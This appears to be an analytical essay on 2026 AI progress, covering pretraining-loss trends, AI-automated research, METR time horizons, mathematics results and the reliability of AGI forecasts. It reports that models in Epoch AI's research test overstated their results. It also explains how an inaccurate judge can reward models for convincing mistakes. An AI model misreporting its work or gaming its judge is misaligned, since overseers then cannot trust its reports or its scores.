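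In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the loss of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. When they fitted the trend with two straight lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. The factor ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

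The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. At these rates, the loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the previous four years. This is surprising because each reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in compute than the last.

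The cause is unclear from the record. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the default explanation should be a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Its next model combined two years of human research, and the company had spare compute to scale it up further. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

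A backlog would also make the earlier trend look too flat, which inflates the ratio between the two slopes. The loss has fallen by a little over 0.04 a year on average since 2022, and the recent pace is still between three and four times that. If this pace comes from catching up on delayed work, it can't last once the company has caught up, but it might last if the company's AI is doing more and more of the research.

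Measures of what the finished models can do show no such break. Techkoll reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index both stayed on trend for OpenAI's models when the loss began to fall faster. But pretraining is only one source of a model's ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

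In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as many steps of reasoning. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss, and the reverse can happen too. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from longer reasoning before 2026 and from pretraining afterwards, overall capability could have kept rising at a steady rate. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation.

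Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had been falling more steadily before. The two companies measured loss on different data, so their loss values aren't comparable.

The apparent bend in Anthropic's pretraining loss suggests that a late start with reinforcement learning does not fully explain the company's higher scores. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage of training. If nothing else had improved, the loss should have continued on its old path. AI perhaps helped with this other improvement, but the signal is faint and ordinary human research could also produce it.

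### When AI does the research alone

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested in October 2026 whether AI models could invent a training method that matched the gain from a recent human method they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a company using them this way would need people to check the work.

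Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These failures conflict less with METR's assessment than they seem to, because METR estimated how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together, whereas Epoch AI tested AI without people. Compared with an older model, Fable 5 nearly doubled people's speed at optimizing a script, but it achieved almost nothing when it had to come up with a new training method on its own.

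Suppose a research project takes ten days: one to choose an idea, seven to write and debug the code, and two to wait for the experiment. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 3.7 days, and the researcher finishes 2.7 times as many projects even though AI has contributed no ideas. METR describes much the same division of work when it concludes that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions without human help.

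Epoch AI's standard was also demanding. The testers chose the human method knowing that it had worked, and most ideas that human researchers try don't work either. AI companies can run far more experiments than a few thousand dollars will buy, and some have stronger internal models than the ones outsiders can test. A 2% score therefore doesn't mean that AI contributes 2% of what a researcher does.

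The tests are harder to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. By the weak-link argument, the uplift stays below 10 if AI doesn't help with an essential tenth of researchers' work. Choosing promising ideas and judging the results probably take up more than a tenth. Researchers can partly compensate by trying many ideas to see which work, but that takes chips, which are already scarce.

An uplift of 3 to 7 would fit the evidence better. Under Cotra's first two steps, it becomes an overall speedup of about 1.4 to 1.8, which is within METR's range. An uplift of this size also doesn't require AI to be good at inventing methods. It would still be a very large change in how research works, given that METR's trial found no speedup in early 2025.

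Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better on its task but did not fully solve it. Both already had information about the human method, so their scores are poor evidence of whether they could have invented it.

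## Whether success on checkable tasks carries over to judgement and ordinary work

AI's clearest successes in research, such as making a script run faster, are on tasks whose results a computer can score. Much other research and most ordinary work can't be scored this way. If AI that gets good at checkable tasks also gets good at the others, the automation of AI research could spread to everything else within a few years. If it doesn't, developers will have to build tests and collect data one field at a time, which would take much longer.

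Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the checker rewards, so the checker's accuracy matters a great deal. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and ten are correct. A perfect checker rewards only those ten. A judge who is 90% accurate on both correct and wrong attempts approves nine of the correct ones and 99 of the wrong ones. More than nine tenths of the rewards then go to mistakes, and the model may learn to make mistakes that convince the judge. Judging a hiring decision or a research plan can take months, and even then the verdict may be unreliable.

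### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress on checkable work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR assembles over a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks METR has to use estimates.
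3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve for how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies the curve as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, which is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the length of the task and b is how steeply success falls. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, and the agent itself usually works several times faster than a person.

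An agent with a long horizon can still fail many short tasks. If its 50% horizon h is 16 hours and the slope b is 1, it succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks but reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

GPT-2 had a horizon of a few seconds in 2019. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 16 hours or more. That is roughly fourteen doublings in seven years, or one every six months. The increase from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview implies a doubling time of less than three months, but that is based on only two models. In data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date.

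METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Finding the 50% point requires tasks that an agent fails about half the time, and few of METR's tasks are hard enough for the best models. The estimate therefore depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to over twenty.

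Adding longer tasks to METR's benchmark is expensive. If five experts each spent 200 hours on one task, METR would pay for 1,000 hours of skilled work to measure how long that task takes. A comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that METR may soon be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

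The measure is also a weak guide to performance in most jobs. The people METR times are new to each task, so an eight-hour task is a day's work for a new freelancer, and an experienced employee might do it much faster. Real work is messier too, and often involves other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

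METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the horizon in some field is a thousand times shorter than in software, and both double every four months, that field is about ten doublings behind, or a little over three years. The AI Futures Project would consider that a long delay, while Narayanan and Kapoor would consider it very short. But the calculation assumes that the weaker field keeps improving at the same rate, and nobody knows whether it would without training data of its own.

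### The results in mathematics

Training on checkable tasks has gone furthest in mathematics. According to Patel, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 one model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

The scale of the change became clear only in the autumn. *Q* (2026), a question-and-answer page from August on how much discovery had accelerated, counted three problems on five well-known lists as solved with AI that year. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. One proved part of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a narrowing sliver of the strip where they might lie, and the new proof ruled them out in a quarter of the strip. Levent Alpöge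 of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the rest on 20 November.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price, a company can afford a 94% failure rate if it can tell which answers are right. Of the results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In a field with no such check, someone would have to read 4,000 plausible answers to find the few hundred good ones.

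Companies choose which results to publish, so a count over a fixed list of problems is better evidence of how far the change extends. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four.

djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Their share of the results in OpenAI's release was similar, at 21%. Some people had thought AI was succeeding only at an easier kind of problem, because a counterexample can sometimes come from a clever search, while a general proof has to cover every case. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at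 Least Not Yet*, an essay from August, sorted the results up to then into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The second category has held up better. For instance, the paper on the Riemann zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

AI may not keep solving open problems at this pace, because people have to supply them. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion". At the recent rate, AI would solve the remaining 68 problems in djbinder's top 100 in about thirteen months, though they are probably harder than those already solved.

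None of this has had much effect outside mathematics yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he doesn't doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could find some. The number of discoveries can also be a poor guide to their practical effect in computer security, where databases of known software flaws have grown much faster than databases of the flaws that attackers exploit.

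### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

Patel expects AI research to follow the same course as mathematics. He argues that today's models are extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many neighbouring fields. These abilities meet only part of what mathematics needs, because its aim is to understand concepts, and settled conjectures matter mostly for the theory they lead to. AI companies, by contrast, want training methods that work, even if nobody knows why. Working through thousands of ideas would therefore be worth far more to them than to mathematicians.

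Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years before researchers published it in 2017, because the main ingredients already existed. An AI that knew the whole literature and tried the combinations might have found it.

This is plausible, but hindsight makes it look easier than it was. The ideas in the 2015 literature could be combined in a huge number of ways, most of them useless. Checking a proof settles whether it is correct, but a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so testing it can take a great many chips. If each attempt cost a million dollars instead of a few hundred, a 6% success rate would be much less attractive.

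Ord objects in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proving statements is not the same as knowing which ones to prove. There are more statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that proved each true one in a microsecond would still never reach the interesting ones by going through them all. Mathematicians somehow go almost straight to good questions. They also open new fields, such as probability theory, which the ancient Greeks could in principle have invented.

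Ord also argues that a question can contain more than half of the information in the finished result. If a theorem takes 100 bits to state, the yes-or-no question already contains 99 of them, and the answer adds one. That is right about information, but it doesn't measure the effort needed to find the answer. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, yet after more than 160 years nobody has proved or disproved it.

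His point about training is stronger. There is no good benchmark for asking questions, so developers have no checkable reward for training AI to do it. Ord claims only that, in August, there was very little evidence on whether AI could do this. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. That is a good answer for AI research as long as the question stays the same, such as how to reach a given level of performance with less computing. It is much weaker if progress comes to depend on an idea as new as probability theory once was.

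Cindy Wu raised a different difficulty on X, which Patel discussed in his replies to critics. Somebody has to define a score before models can be trained to improve it, and if it is poorly chosen, models may raise it without getting better at what it is meant to measure. Wu thinks that turning vague goals into scores that avoid this problem is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that developers can use pretraining loss and speed at learning new video games, as well as broader tests, such as whether an AI trained only on old texts can work out general relativity.

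At least part of Wu's objection still holds after this reply. OpenAI's record shows that pretraining loss doesn't measure everything a company wants from a model. A company could also raise a model's score on unfamiliar video games by training it on thousands of others, without making it learn anything else faster.

Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed with Patel in November whether AI research is checkable. Erdil's forecasts imply that he expects success on measurable tasks to carry over slowly. His median date for full automation is 13 years after he expects AI to be able to beat any video game, a test close to one of Patel's own.

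### What researchers find hard

In September 2026, Patel asked three researchers at smaller AI companies what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. They gave three rather different answers (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, thinks AI is unlikely to become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment while continuing to lag in the real world, because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that carry over.

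John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that models have weak judgement and can't check their own work well enough. He described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, some call it AGI, and after a month of use it starts to feel dumb. A model may write far more code than a person, but it doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the parts it does badly slow down the rest. Both models in Epoch AI's research test overstated what they had achieved, which fits his description.

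Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, wondered how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, even a huge number of AI researchers might spend their time refining a method with limited room to improve.

Schulman's cycle can support either side. Each model disappoints people after a while, but it also matches human ability in some areas where the last one was weak. If few weaknesses remain, a couple more cycles might be enough to fix them.

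AI might have enormous effects without mastering ordinary work. Christiano told Patel that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. An AI's failure at some ordinary jobs would therefore be weak evidence that it is safe.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An AI system that proves famous theorems can still miscount coffee mugs, and researchers call this uneven ability the "jagged frontier". Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured it with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

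The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or sixteen times in a row. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but passed only 86% of the families on average. The stricter test also separates models that otherwise look similar:

| Model | Right on a single try | Families passed |
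|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would pass only about 70% of the families. It does better because it tends to get the same few questions wrong, and predictable failures are easier to work around. Across all 18 models, random errors account for about half of the shortfall.

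These results don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Human raters, working without tools, got 91% of the final set's original questions right, but nobody tested their consistency by asking them the same question four times. Kelly and colleagues show that people and models make different mistakes. Models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures, while people did the reverse. How hard a task is for a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. If a system proved the Riemann hypothesis, an employer would still learn little about whether it could read a floor plan.

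Visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. These are not failures of judgement, and more reasoning hardly reduces them. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of mathematical families it passed rose by 42 percentage points, but the share of visual families rose by only 3. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors are closer to poor judgement, and could be damaging in a job where the unusual detail is the one that matters.

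A computer can check the answers to all of these questions, so developers can train on similar ones. Claude Fable's score rose from 50% of families in version 5.1 to 74% in version 5.2. Fast progress on this test therefore might not show that skills carry over to work that is hard to score.

### Which results would show that judgement is following

More proofs would say little about judgement, however famous the problems, because a computer can check them. Tests in which people or later events decide the score would be more informative:

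| Test | Judgement is following if | Judgement is lagging if |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians rate open questions without knowing whether a person or an AI proposed them, and later work shows which were fruitful | AI's questions do as well as those of good mathematicians | AI solves other people's questions but proposes mostly dull ones |
| A program and a panel of experts score the same work | The gap between the two scores shrinks with each new model | The program's scores rise and the experts' hardly move |
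| Researchers measure time horizons in fields where developers have done little training | Horizons grow about as fast as in software | They stay flat until developers collect data from that field |
| AI takes on whole paid projects, from the client's first message to delivery | Clients accept the work without repairs | People still have to finish or redo most projects |

The third test bears most directly on the pace of the transition, because it distinguishes fields where AI is behind but improving from fields where it isn't improving. But once a field looks valuable, AI companies start collecting data and building training tasks for it, so rising scores could come from that training instead of from skills learned elsewhere. Researchers would need to choose the fields in advance and find out what the developers had trained on, which companies rarely disclose.

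## How far surveys and forecasts can be trusted

Tests like these would take years, so many people rely on what experts expect. Surveys of AI experts go back more than a decade, and their results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. In recent years, forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress more often than they have overestimated it.

### What AI researchers have expected

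*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes polls from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than other AI researchers do.

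A later survey supports that suspicion. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, questioned people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that which conference people attended affected every forecast. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. Across the whole sample, the median respondent saw a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and an equal chance that within 50 years it could do 99%.

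*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey, which AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The survey questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their forecast reached 50% in 2116.

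The 69 years between these dates are hard to explain. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents were also told in both questions to consider what was feasible and ignore how quickly employers would adopt the technology. AI Impacts also found a gap of more than sixty years in its 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suspect a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answer. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that machines would take over late. Going through particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or thought about adoption despite instructions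 not to. The jobs they named don't inspire much confidence, because the most common category, well ahead of healthcare, was computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest.

A second framing effect comes from whether the question asks for a probability or a year. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and the other half gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the first method put the 50% date 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

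Turning the answers into a single date also takes judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. If three people put the chance of general AI by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%, the average is 40% but the median is 20%, and neither is obviously the right summary. For the half of the sample asked about fixed years, those years usually went no further than 50 years ahead, so anything after about 2073 comes from the fitted curve, and the date of 2116 depends partly on the method.

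Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. In *FAQ*, a defence of the method, Grace notes that a larger survey of AI researchers had a response rate of just 4%. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This suggests that the respondents were a reasonable mix of those groups, but people with strong views about AI may still have been more willing to answer.

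### What they expected after human-level AI

AI Impacts also asked what would follow once machines could do every task. These are the median answers:

| Statement | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years | 20% | 20% |
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically within 30 years | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% |
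| AI is vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% |

The last row's argument was that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median researcher thus thought Good's feedback loop was about as likely as not, but gave a takeoff of two years or less only a 10% chance.

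In 2022, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2060. In 2023, that date moved up to 2047, while the answers in the table didn't change. ChatGPT and GPT-4 evidently changed researchers' minds about when human-level AI would arrive, but not about how fast change would follow.

In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants were comfortable at least speculating about an intelligence explosion as if it followed naturally from automating AI research. They differed widely on when it would happen and how quickly.

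The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked a more precise question: whether six years of progress, like that from 2018 to 2024, would soon happen in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with excellent records at predicting world events, gave it 8%. The estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Six years of progress in two would be a threefold speedup. METR's best estimate for Anthropic, a single company, is about twofold, so the event in the question has not happened, but it looks a good deal closer than the 8% forecast implies.

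### The newest panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and that is on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

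The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it moves the expert's 50% date to the late 2050s and puts the chance by 2039 at about 20%. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of meeting a higher standard before 2028. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematics results and METR's assessment of Anthropic, but six months of news probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

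Panellists were also predicting each other's opinions, and a majority might not recognize AGI until some time after it arrived. The institute's first report had already misinterpreted answers to a similar question. It presented forecasts of how many panellists would eventually choose each of three scenarios as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who thought rapid progress almost impossible, but expected a quarter of the panel to eventually choose that scenario, would have answered 25%. The institute corrected the report and its announcement after critics pointed this out, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

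On Metaculus, about 1,800 people have answered a question on when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system, by criteria that include assembling a model car. In early 2026 the median answer was August 2032. The newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026) put the median at 2031 in February, and at about 2027 for the easier milestone of "weakly general" AI. Both readings predate the autumn, so the medians may be earlier now.

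The Metaculus date moved most when chatbots first became impressive. The Decoder reported at the time that it had jumped from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. It was still close to that in early 2026, after several years of rapid progress. One possible reason is that the forecasters had correctly anticipated this progress. Another is that robots capable of building a model car were not advancing as fast as language models.

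Metaculus gives a date nearly twenty years earlier than the institute's, even though its definition requires physical skill and the institute's does not. Differences in who answers must matter a great deal, as must the institute's demand for top professional performance in every office job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, found the same split more widely, with prediction markets and models based on computing power pointing to the 2030s and the latest large survey of researchers it cites pointing to 2047.

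### How past forecasts have done

In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like old predictions that had already failed.

A forecast that something will happen in 15 to 25 years is soon enough to interest people but can't be checked for a long time. Some recent surveys fall in this range. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents put machines that can do every task 24 years away. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI 24 years away. These were different people answering different questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to doubt that the number comes from a detailed model of what remains to be done. Forecasts for 2027, by contrast, can be checked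 soon.

Short-range forecasts are easier to grade. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity for a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the first 38 questions with known answers. These are the probabilities they had given to what AI went on to achieve:

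| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about all technology. But the four AI results are not independent surprises, because language models improved across tasks together, and anyone who missed that general improvement would have got all four questions wrong.

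Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group's median was much more accurate than a typical member, but still no better than extending the trend. This gives some support to the AI Futures Project's use of extrapolation, at least over a year or two. The tournament offers little guidance for longer periods. Forecasters who did well on the short-range questions did not share a particular view of long-term risks, so a good record on benchmarks doesn't show whose view of superintelligence to trust.

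Forecasters kept underestimating AI in 2026. In the spring, the institute's experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Mathematics surprised people far more. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a follow-up from December 2024 in which the median date was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

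Todd graded several groups' forecasts of AI progress over eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd has a stake in this result because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he says his own forecasts were also too slow. For example, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

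Forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close on benchmarks, though too low on a test of hacking skill. On one coding benchmark, forecasters expected 88% and the best model got 81%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They have therefore predicted AI's short-run economic effects better than its capabilities.

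Company leaders did much worse in some other tallies. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the most prominent predictions, counted one hit and four misses by September. One miss was Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and hit-or-miss grading counts a forecast that comes true six months late the same as one that is decades out. Todd's rule of thumb, which allows for lateness, is that what leaders said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen.

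Success rates also depend on how bold the predictions are. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, rates its own year-ahead forecasts since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and it could have scored higher by making safer predictions.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* makes enough numerical predictions that people can check them as events unfold. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities it forecast for 2025 were progressing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary estimate in July, based on more data, was nearer 75%.

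Accuracy varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on a coding benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used, because the group had published a graph with an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it. Averaging over separate predictions instead of categories would have raised the February grade from 65% to 75% or more.

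At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than this simple calculation gives, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

The group graded its own work, but an outsider reached a fairly similar result. The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) assessed 53 predictions in April and found 27 confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and 4 behind schedule. The other 22 were emerging or not yet testable.

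That is a very good record for a forecast this specific. But it covers the least controversial part of the scenario, in which people still do most of the research and AI improves along existing trends. A sceptic about the intelligence explosion could have accepted nearly all of it. The grades so far are therefore weak evidence about whether a company's AI will become superintelligent within a year of automating its coding.

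### How to read a forecast

A scenario usually describes the outcome its writers find most likely, which can come much earlier than their median estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 9% in 2030, and 47% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* was built around its writers' most likely year, so they would have expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the story.

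Many forecasts also depend on a condition that headlines leave out. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey assumed that no major disruption would hold back science, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. To turn these into unconditional forecasts, a reader needs to know how likely each condition is to hold.

In the December 2026 LessWrong post *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that forecasters from the Swift Centre put the chance of a deliberate delay of a year or more at 19%. A delay that long would push any arrival in 2027 into 2028 or later, so a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 would fall to about 40%. Oscar estimates that including shorter delays as well moves the group's median date back by seven to nine months.

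This calculation assumes that a delay is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. But fast progress could make a delay more likely, if governments act only once progress becomes alarming, or less likely, if it leaves them no time to act.

Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence when they rely on the same source. All of the contributors to the AI Futures Project's November update moved towards 2027, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single cause. Davidson and Christiano moved towards earlier dates partly because of the same assessment. Most of the evidence in that assessment is redacted. If METR's estimate is too high, all of these forecasts are wrong in the same direction, and averaging them won't correct the error.

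A group's average forecast can shift just because new people join, even if no member changes their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) therefore follows named individuals. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

### Who makes forecasts, and what they stand to gain

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and finds only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". AI researchers know the technology, but few have practice at forecasting. Superforecasters earned their reputations by predicting events a few months or years away, mostly in politics, and may know little about AI. Metaculus users volunteer, so they are probably more interested in AI than most people.

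Leaders of AI companies benefit when investors and recruits believe that powerful AI is close. They also see unreleased models, so their forecasts draw on information that outsiders lack. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. This forecast suited Anthropic's commercial interests, and it now looks more reasonable than many people thought then, at least for mathematics.

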